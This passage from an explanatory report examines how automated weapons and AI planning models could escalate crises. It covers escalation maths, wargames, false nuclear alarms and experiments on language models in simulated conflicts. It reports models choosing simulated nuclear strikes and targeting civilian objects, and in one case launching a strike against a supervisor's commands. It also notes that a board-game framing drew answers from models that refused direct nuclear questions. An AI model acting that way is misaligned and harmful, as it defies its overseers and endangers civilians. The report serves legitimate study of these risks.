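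War would be worse in other ways, because opposing armies have no common authority that can halt both sides at once, as a stock exchange can halt all its participants. A missile strike also cannot be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards.

Physical weapons are also much slower than trades. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in milliseconds, whereas a missile has to be built, loaded and flown. The comparison therefore fits cyberattacks best. A Defense One article describes a hypothetical case in which two countries have automated defences that trace every intrusion to its source and attack the network it came from. The other side's defences treat each counterattack as a new intrusion and strike back. Even if officials notice early, whichever country stops first leaves itself exposed to the other's attacks.

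### A model of responses to responses

A simple model shows when an exchange grows. Suppose each side responds with *k* times the attack it thinks it has suffered, and its sensors and analysis inflate the real attack by a factor *m*. An attack of size *A* then brings a response of size *kmA*. After *n* responses, the size is:

*A* × (*km*)^*n*

The exchange grows if *km* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A government could therefore escalate while believing it is showing restraint. For example, if it orders each response to be four-fifths as strong as the attack, *k* is 0.8. If its network also counts every two attackers as three, *m* is 1.5 and *km* is 1.2, so each response is 20 per cent larger than the attack that prompted it.

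Now suppose a response comes every 10 seconds, and leaders need five minutes to find out what is happening and agree on an order. That leaves time for 30 responses. The table gives the size of the latest attack as a multiple of the first.

| *km* | After 1 minute (6 responses) | After 5 minutes (30 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 237 |

When *km* is 0.9, the exchange has almost died out before leaders decide anything, but when it is 1.2, attacks have grown to 237 times the size of the one that first reached their attention. If responses are a minute apart, only five fit into the same period, and attacks grow 2.5-fold at a *km* of 1.2.

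The two sides can have different values of *km*. If it is 1.5 for one side and 0.8 for the other, each pair of responses multiplies the attack by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, much as the two pricing programs together drove up the price. The second side is already replying with less force than it received, but its value would have to fall below 0.67 to stop the growth. It could make that change alone if it accepted the military disadvantage. Experts in a wargame that Breaking Defense described in 2024 similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to.

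Nobody appears to have measured *k* or *m* for a real force, and both would change during a fight. Jamming could raise *m* by filling screens with false contacts. Commanders might become cautious and lower *k*, if the software still let them.

### Where the growth stops

A 237-fold increase would also require weapons that never run out. In the next table, the first attack uses 10 drones, *km* is 1.2 and a response comes every 10 seconds. The table adds the same limits on ammunition, range and reloading for both sides.

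| Limit on each side | Last increase in size | Largest single attack | Drones launched by both sides in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Still growing at 5 minutes | 2,374 | About 14,200 |
| 1,000 drones | 190 seconds | 301 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 drones, but only 200 within range | 100 seconds | 62 | 400 |
| 1,000 drones, with at most 50 launched per response | 90 seconds | 50 | About 1,300 |

The exchange stops growing after about three minutes because both sides have used all their drones, but their leaders still haven't reached a decision. A government with no drones left may fear the next attack and turn to missiles or crewed aircraft. Limited range keeps the exchange smaller, as long as neither side moves more launchers forward.

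With a limit on launches, the attacks level off at 50 drones, and each side still has about a third of its stock after five minutes. Leaders would find it easier to stop because they would still have drones in reserve. Slow reloading, normally a weakness, would make this exchange easier to control.

Cyberattacks use no ammunition, but they are limited by the number of weaknesses in the target's network that the defenders have not yet fixed. Each attack may reveal one of these weaknesses to the defenders.

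### Red lines written into software

The model treats *k* as constant, but military rules usually contain thresholds. A force may ignore a drone near its border but strike back hard if the drone crosses the border. An exchange that would die out below the threshold can therefore escalate once an attack exceeds it.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI controls many millions of drones along hostile borders. The paper presents it as an avoidable possibility, not a forecast. Leaders want to look tough in negotiations, so they tighten their defence policies and code them directly into the drones. The rules are limited in scope at first, but the drones counterattack excessively, and each counterattack crosses another of the opposing side's thresholds for retaliation. Leaders find this process hard to reverse,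 and doing so makes them look weak to their own public. The scenario ends in a world war that kills almost everyone.

That ending depends on machines that can keep fighting as the people behind them die, and no army has anything close to this. But a short chain of counterattacks needs only two ordinary rules. Suppose country A programs its forces to destroy the launch site of any drone that crosses a border river, and country B programs its missiles to strike the base used to launch any attack on its soil. A storm blows one of B's drones over the river. A's forces destroy the launch site, and B's missiles then hit an airbase in A, although neither government approved this sequence of attacks.

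Leaders have a reason to commit themselves in this way, because a threat is more convincing if they cannot back out. But the threat only deters an opponent who knows about it, so a secret red line can start a war without having deterred anyone. If leaders publish the red line, any third party that wants a war can learn how to provoke one.

The Cuban Missile Crisis shows the value of being able to ignore a red line. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that if Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers on the island shot one down, killing its pilot. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) notes that they acted without Moscow's permission. Software programmed with the advisers' rule would have launched the attack, but Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached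 a settlement the next day.

### Signs of restraint and claims of accident

Opponents in a crisis watch for signs that the other side wants to stop, such as a captain turning his ship away or a pilot deliberately firing wide. In its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the American research institute RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to reduce tension. Software that sorts contacts into "hostile" and "not hostile" might keep treating a departing warship as hostile because its type and nationality have not changed.

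An automated system that stops firing is also hard to interpret. Its operators may have ordered a pause, or it may have lost its radio link or run out of missiles. A government that tries to reassure its opponent by putting people back in charge of its weapons may struggle to prove that it has done so. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from the outside and may differ only in a single software setting.

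Announcing that an attack was an accident doesn't prove it, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Scharre illustrates this with the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles. Soviet leaders could have asked Washington about them over the hotline, but the answer would have told them little, because the United States would also have denied a real launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him.

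Small numbers can therefore help people recognise an accident, but that clue disappears if many weapons share the same fault.

Even forces on the same side can open fire in response to a machine's mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery locked onto an American F-16, according to Scharre. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody died. The two services could compare records afterwards to work out what had happened, but enemies would have to decide how to respond without seeing each other's records.

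### Sensors that serve conventional and nuclear forces

An exchange with conventional weapons becomes much more dangerous if it damages something that nuclear forces also need. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. An early-warning radar, for example, may both track conventional missiles and warn of a nuclear attack.

Suppose an attacker destroys such a radar to clear a path for its bombers. The defender also loses part of its nuclear warning. It knows that an enemy planning a nuclear strike would want to blind it first, so it disperses its missile launchers and raises their alert level. The attacker's satellites detect this, and its leaders have to consider whether the defender is preparing to fire. Neither government has decided to use nuclear weapons, but each has reason to fear that the other is about to.

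Automation could start this sequence without anyone choosing it. A drone that searches for radar transmissions will target an early-warning radar unless someone has programmed it not to. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could attack nuclear delivery systems, command systems, and sensitive components such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. They argue that even if an attacker had little hope of disarming its opponent this way, the mere possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

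In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one such target, an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. A Ukrainian official said Russia used such radars to monitor Ukraine's drones and missiles, while American officials worried that Moscow would see the strike as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. Russia's published policy listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use any. Ukraine had chosen the target deliberately, and Russian leaders had time to interpret the attack in the context of a long conventional war.

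Kimball warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI-planned attacks by autonomous weapons on nuclear-related sites could prompt nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but does not identify the strike. Indian missiles hit Nur Khan airbase, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The Nur Khan strike shows how close conventional attacks can come to nuclear forces, but it is not evidence that an autonomous weapon selected a nuclear target.

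### RAND's wargame in East Asia

No one has fought a war between two heavily automated forces, so researchers have had people play one out in a wargame. In RAND's game, China fought the United States and its allies, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda describes the game move by move in a 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

In a wargame, the United States and Japan held a joint exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched. Its AI adviser then recommended blockading a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The move baffled the American players, and the blockade failed.

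China next turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot the aircraft down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first loss of life in the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets and caused casualties. When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

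RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, though, the clearest turning points are misunderstandings between people. Chinese players may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk, and the Americans could not work out what the AI's blockade was for. Fukuda describes no long exchange of automated fire like the one in the model.

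The report also concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, as was mostly true of the allies in the game. On the Chinese side, machines made many of the decisions and people were aboard the submarine. The allies' approach was safer, but it left China to decide when the conflict escalated. These findings come from an exploratory game, and different players might have behaved differently.

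Other research found less effect from AI itself. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 in which players were uncertain how far a rival great power had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. But the games examined how people respond to a rival's capabilities, so they do not show what happens when machines respond to each other within seconds. A separate RAND study, written for the US Air Force, found that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence and rarely causes it, and that the greatest risk comes from several technologies acting together.

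### Whether losing a drone calms a crisis

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran experimental wargames in which 28 people with military experience responded to a crisis between two invented countries, one of them an American ally. In every game, the other country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was an uncrewed Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. He assigned the players at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

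| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended retaliatory strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken the enemy's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the enemy | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone favoured diplomacy and changes in how their forces operated. One moved later flights farther from the border. Another proposed escorting the next drones with fighter jets and threatened to strike back if the enemy attacked again. Under that plan, the restraint might be brief because the next missile could kill a pilot.

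Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. But if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers supported the result. Military Times raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way.

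Two pairs of real events fit his findings. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States began a huge military mobilisation. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone on 20 June 2019, President Trump called off the planned strike even though the drone had cost $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference.

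The Forge's paper draws the opposite lesson from the same incident. It argues that Iran was willing to fire because the aircraft had no crew, and that drones therefore tempt leaders into riskier actions. Its second example is from 2023, when a Russian fighter trying to dump fuel on an American Reaper drone's sensors collided with the drone over the Black Sea.

Both arguments can be right, because drones could make incidents more frequent while making each one less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg himself expects drones to bring more frequent conflicts of generally lower intensity, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. If 10 incidents with crewed aircraft each had a 5 per cent chance of serious escalation, the chance that at least one would escalate is 40 per cent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 1 per cent but the number of incidents rose to 30, the overall chance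 would fall to 26 per cent. With 60 incidents, it would be 45 per cent, higher than with crewed aircraft.

None of this evidence shows how people respond when a machine kills someone by mistake. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost a remotely piloted aircraft with no one aboard. If an autonomous interceptor shot down an airliner, the victims' government would be responding to deaths, and the fact that the interceptor had no crew would give it little reason for restraint.

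### Whether accidents start wars

Sceptics argue that a flash war is unlikely because leaders must still choose to fight. Military accidents have been common, but wars that nobody wanted are very hard to find. Even wars that begin because one side fears an imminent attack are rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980.

Nuclear powers have also tolerated serious accidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India took two days to explain publicly what had happened, but Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, which made restraint easier.

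*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, makes the related objection that common fears about military AI often ignore how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process with several checks. It considers the real risk from these problems low. But CNA measured that risk in civilian casualties and friendly fire, and an error that kills few people can still alarm another government.

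An automated exchange would not by itself commit two countries to a long war. The systems would soon run out of supplies, and people would have to decide whether to mobilise troops and send more weapons. But leaders might have to make that choice after losing an airbase or hundreds of people, whereas Pakistan's leaders in 2022 faced one missile and had days to think about it. Public anger, fear of a second attack and the need to protect their remaining weapons would make it harder for leaders to stop.

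The historical record also comes mostly from wars in which people controlled each response. Kennedy could ignore an agreed rule, and Petrov could disbelieve his computer. A force that automates its first few responses removes some of the human decisions that kept earlier accidents small, so we can't use those accidents to estimate how often automated responses would lead to war.

Leaders could also lose control of a conflict without handing any weapon over to software. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of a flash war in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. In the story, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and even the leaders who authorised the exchange are not sure what caused the war.

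## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

A language model can push a government towards escalation without controlling any weapon, because its advice can shape a decision that a person formally makes. Suppose a destroyer disappears near a disputed island, and an admiral gives her staff two hours to prepare a response. They ask a planning model for options. It returns five, ranks a missile strike on the nearest radar site first, and describes the other side as "preparing further attacks". The admiral picks the second option, a smaller strike, and believes she has shown restraint, but the list did not include privately asking the other side what had happened to the ship.

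The admiral made the decision, but the model had selected and ranked her options and described the enemy. She may have trusted it too much (automation bias), though even a sceptical commander can struggle to notice a missing option.

Researchers study this risk by placing language models in simulated crises and recording the models' choices. In many of these experiments, the model plays the national leader, so the results show what a model tends to favour but not how much its advice would influence a real commander.

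### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Each model played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 turns, while another model described the consequences of their actions. The options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

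Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the responses of AI models and more than 200 national-security experts to a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' responses.

A 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues came closer to loss of control in the ordinary sense. Among the 12 newer models tested, there were cases where a model launched a simulated nuclear strike against a supervisor's commands, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

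Models can also recommend unlawful attacks in a conventional war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, which breaks the legal rule that armies must distinguish these from military targets. The breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent, so an army's legal risk depends partly on which model it chooses.

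### Nuclear crises between three models

In the most detailed experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models played 21 games across seven scenarios, for a total of 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 described actions, each with a hidden value. These are some of them:

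| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

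| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games with an action at 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it ordered a tactical nuclear strike on the grounds that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won.

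The models also made wrong predictions when an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into full nuclear war. A planning model could mislead a commander in the same way if it assumed that an enemy would always show restraint because it had done so before.

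Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars to accidents in his main text, but some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choice. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. Its prompt stated that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

The models also showed some restraint. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to do it. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. But no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to make opponents back down, with only 25 per cent of 268 actions at nuclear levels leading to de-escalation on the next turn.

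Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines included a threatened coup and a feared first strike, and either could have made a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

### How an escalation score can mislead

To build an escalation score, researchers list the possible actions, give each a value or category, and calculate an average or count how often a model exceeds a threshold. These choices can change which model looks most dangerous.

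Games with the same average score on Payne's scale can end very differently. Ten turns of all-out conventional war average 100, and so do nine turns at pre-crisis positions followed by one full nuclear attack that destroys cities. The scale also extends much further above zero than below it. Complete surrender scores −95, which is not enough to cancel out one turn of all-out conventional war.

A threat can also score higher than an attack. Threatening to destroy cities scores 850, while carrying out several nuclear strikes scores 725. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but he counts actions scoring 450 or above, which include the most serious threats. According to his appendix, states threatened strategic strikes three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike could therefore be lower than 95 per cent.

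*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion. But the escalation rate gives hostile rhetoric the same weight as military posturing or leaving the alliance, so the result shows that the models became more confrontational but not how much closer they came to war.

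### Restraint in the largest test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 crises and policy choices written by experts. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

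Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model, so an average of its answers would make it look moderate.

The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on how the prompt was worded. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect actual policy, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a military staff that used such a model to play North Korea in an exercise could come to expect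 a nuclear threat partly because of the country's name.

The list of options also affected the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all four policy areas, the alternatives the models proposed usually combined listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A commander who sees only a ranked list would miss those conditions.

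### Training text or an instruction to win

Models may play aggressively because they learn to do so from their training text. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* quotes the nuclear policy experts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that this text contains much about coercion and the logic of nuclear war but relatively little about de-escalation.

An experiment with different languages offers indirect evidence. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose only Alpha's last move. Launching a nuclear weapon destroyed Beta and won the game. Touchent used three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. These are some of the launch rates when Alpha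 was already winning and had no need to launch:

| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

In a further test using the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, so translating the prompt cannot explain the whole effect. Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations from the atomic bombings, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

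This result fits the training-text explanation but does not prove it. AI companies do not disclose their training data, and later safety training may also work differently across languages. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts.

A game described in War on the Rocks gives more direct evidence that a model's assigned goal matters. AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, going no further than demonstrations of nuclear weapons. They avoided war again after Red received more tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. Each version had only a few runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

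GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, and its behaviour varied enormously with the task:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Action at 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Be ahead in territory when time runs out | Action at 450 or above in 100% of games |
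| Touchent, Alpha already winning | Advise leaders who expect to win | Nuclear launch in 100% of runs in English |

We can't compare these percentages directly, because a game contains many choices and an answer contains only one. Even so, a fixed tendency towards nuclear war would not easily explain them. The tests also differed in their rules, opponents and available options, so we can't tell from the percentages which part of the task made the difference.

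The task does not fully explain the models' behavior either, since Claude Opus never launched when Alpha was already winning, while GPT-5.2, given the same English prompt, always did. The most likely explanation is that a goal of winning brings out different tendencies in different models.

### A war without costs

In Touchent's game, launching was the correct move by the stated rules because it guaranteed victory and the prompt did not mention civilians or any downside to launching. Similarly, the interceptor battery in the earlier example fired too readily because its designers had not made it account for the risk of war.

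In Payne's games, nuclear combat destroyed much of both sides' forces, and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose full nuclear war. But territory decided most games, and a concession gave the opponent an advantage on that turn. The models' refusal to concede could therefore reflect a general tendency or a sensible response to the rules.

None of these experiments varied only the cost of war. The closest evidence comes from Claude Sonnet's English runs in which Alpha was already winning. Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral terms, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The model produced its reasoning and decision together, so this doesn't show that thinking about victims prevented a launch. A better test would include civilian deaths in the score in only half of the games.

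### The same question asked five times

A model that gives different answers to the same question can look aggressive in one experiment and restrained in the next. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times per model, and all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The test was demanding because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows answers to vary.

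Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If five officers each run the model once, the chance that at least one gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one.

Much of the apparent aggression of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, comes from inconsistency. In the benchmark, 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. But inconsistency cannot explain why GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 of Touchent's English runs in which Alpha was already winning. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

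Researchers can separate a stable tendency from chance only by repeating the same test. Touchent did this, as did Jensen and colleagues, but Payne spread 21 games over seven scenarios and six pairings of models, so most combinations occurred at most once. His results show what the models can do, but are weak evidence of how often they would do it.

### From a game to a headquarters

Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model playing a game has no reason to act as if lives were at stake, so its launch rate in the game does not predict how often it would recommend a real strike. But armed forces use wargames to prepare plans, so a military model could receive very similar prompts. The game format could then get an answer from a model that would refuse a direct question.

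A deployed system would also have different instructions and access to military documents, and officers would review its output. These differences could make its advice more cautious, or more aggressive if a military customer asked for a model that refuses less often. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately because their results apply only to the versions they used. None of the experiments described here tested GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released.

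Human players escalate too, as they did in RAND's East Asia wargame. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that models are more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues did compare the two, but the models they used are now several generations old. Even a model no more aggressive than the average officer could create a new risk if many headquarters used it, because its copies may share the same bias, while officers disagree with one another.

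The largest gap in the evidence is that these experiments do not show whether a model's recommendations change commanders' decisions. Researchers could test this by giving teams of officers the same simulated crisis and providing a planning model to some of the teams, chosen at random.

### Language models in military planning

The Pentagon is bringing language models into planning. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI to provide AI planning tools to the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is also meant to give commanders options. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications, and expect the newest models to become part of existing military tools.

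Armies are also trying out AI in exercises. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that the US Army's III Armored Corps tested "emerging AI tools" in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, which the Army announced on 20 October 2026. The term could cover much more than language models. In September, NATO staff used AI to help write material for an exercise. These announcements confirm that armed forces are developing and testing such tools, but they don't show that a language model helped plan any particular strike.

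Using AI to write exercises also creates a risk, because an invented report can be mistaken for a real one. This happened without AI on 9 November 1979, when a recorded missile-attack scenario spread beyond the headquarters of North American air defence and American fighters took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review describes how AI tools could cause a similar mistake: one assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing without the exercise label, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends an urgent response.

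## Human approval: what it is meant to catch and when it fails

When software recommends a response to an attack that never happened, an officer can still reject the recommendation. The Pentagon relies on this kind of check when it says that commanders remain in charge of every decision. How well the check works depends on what the officer knows, how much time they have, and what they risk by refusing.

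### What an officer could catch

Suppose targeting software nominates a truck beside a bridge, and an officer has to approve the strike. The officer might notice any of four problems:

- The software has identified the target wrongly, and the truck is an ambulance.
- The target is lawful but unwise to hit, because the truck is full of ammunition and the explosion would destroy a bridge that the brigade needs.
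- The situation has changed, because a ceasefire began after the software made its nomination.
- The alarm is implausible, because the software reports 300 enemy trucks on a road that was empty ten minutes ago.

A better recognition model would help with the ambulance but not with the bridge or the ceasefire. To spot those problems, the officer needs information that the software doesn't have, such as the brigade's plans for next week.

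The officer also needs time to use that knowledge, and evidence from a source other than the software. If the screen shows only the word "truck" and a blurred image, the officer can do little more than agree. The officer must also be competent, which includes knowing how the software usually fails, and must have the authority to refuse without having to justify every refusal to a general.

A person can approve the wrong target even when several sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers may have seen what the intercepts had led them to expect, which would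 mean the reports were less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks that software that flags contradictions might have helped him, but he still wants a person to make the decision in ground combat.

### Three false alarms of nuclear war

In November 1979 an exercise scenario caused a false alarm. Officers discovered the error by checking independent evidence, the data coming directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip made screens at American command posts show incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors had again detected nothing.

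Petrov had less information in September 1983. He distrusted the alarm because it showed just five missiles, the Soviet satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

Attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an attack each time the system checks for one. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. The probability that an alarm means an attack is:

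(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

In a million checks, we would expect one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1 per cent of alarms would signal a real attack. Further evidence can change this figure greatly. In the table, we assume that a second, independent sensor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first. We also assume that one in 100 real attacks would start with only five missiles, whereas half of all false alarms would show five.

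| Evidence | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| Alarm from one sensor | 0.1% |
| Alarm from one sensor, nothing from the second | 0.001% |
| Alarm from both sensors | 50% |
| Alarm from one sensor in a crisis, when the initial chance is one in 1,000 | 50% |
| The same alarm in a crisis, showing only five missiles | 2% |

The crisis rows are closer to Petrov's position. Three and a half weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. An alarm that an officer could safely dismiss in a quiet year might have been as likely true as false at that time. Petrov later said he had never been sure he was right.

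Software could make the same calculation if its engineers had thought to include the number of missiles. Petrov's judgement was valuable because he could use a consideration that nobody had programmed. But he reported to superiors, who could have rejected the false warning if he had passed it on. Three alarms are too few to show how often officers would judge correctly. An officer who found every alarm implausible would also dismiss a real attack.

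Petrov was not rewarded for his judgement at the time. He said he was reprimanded for not keeping his logbook properly during the alarm. An officer who expects to be punished for departing from procedure has a reason to report the next warning to his superiors, even if he doubts it.

### Fifty seconds per target

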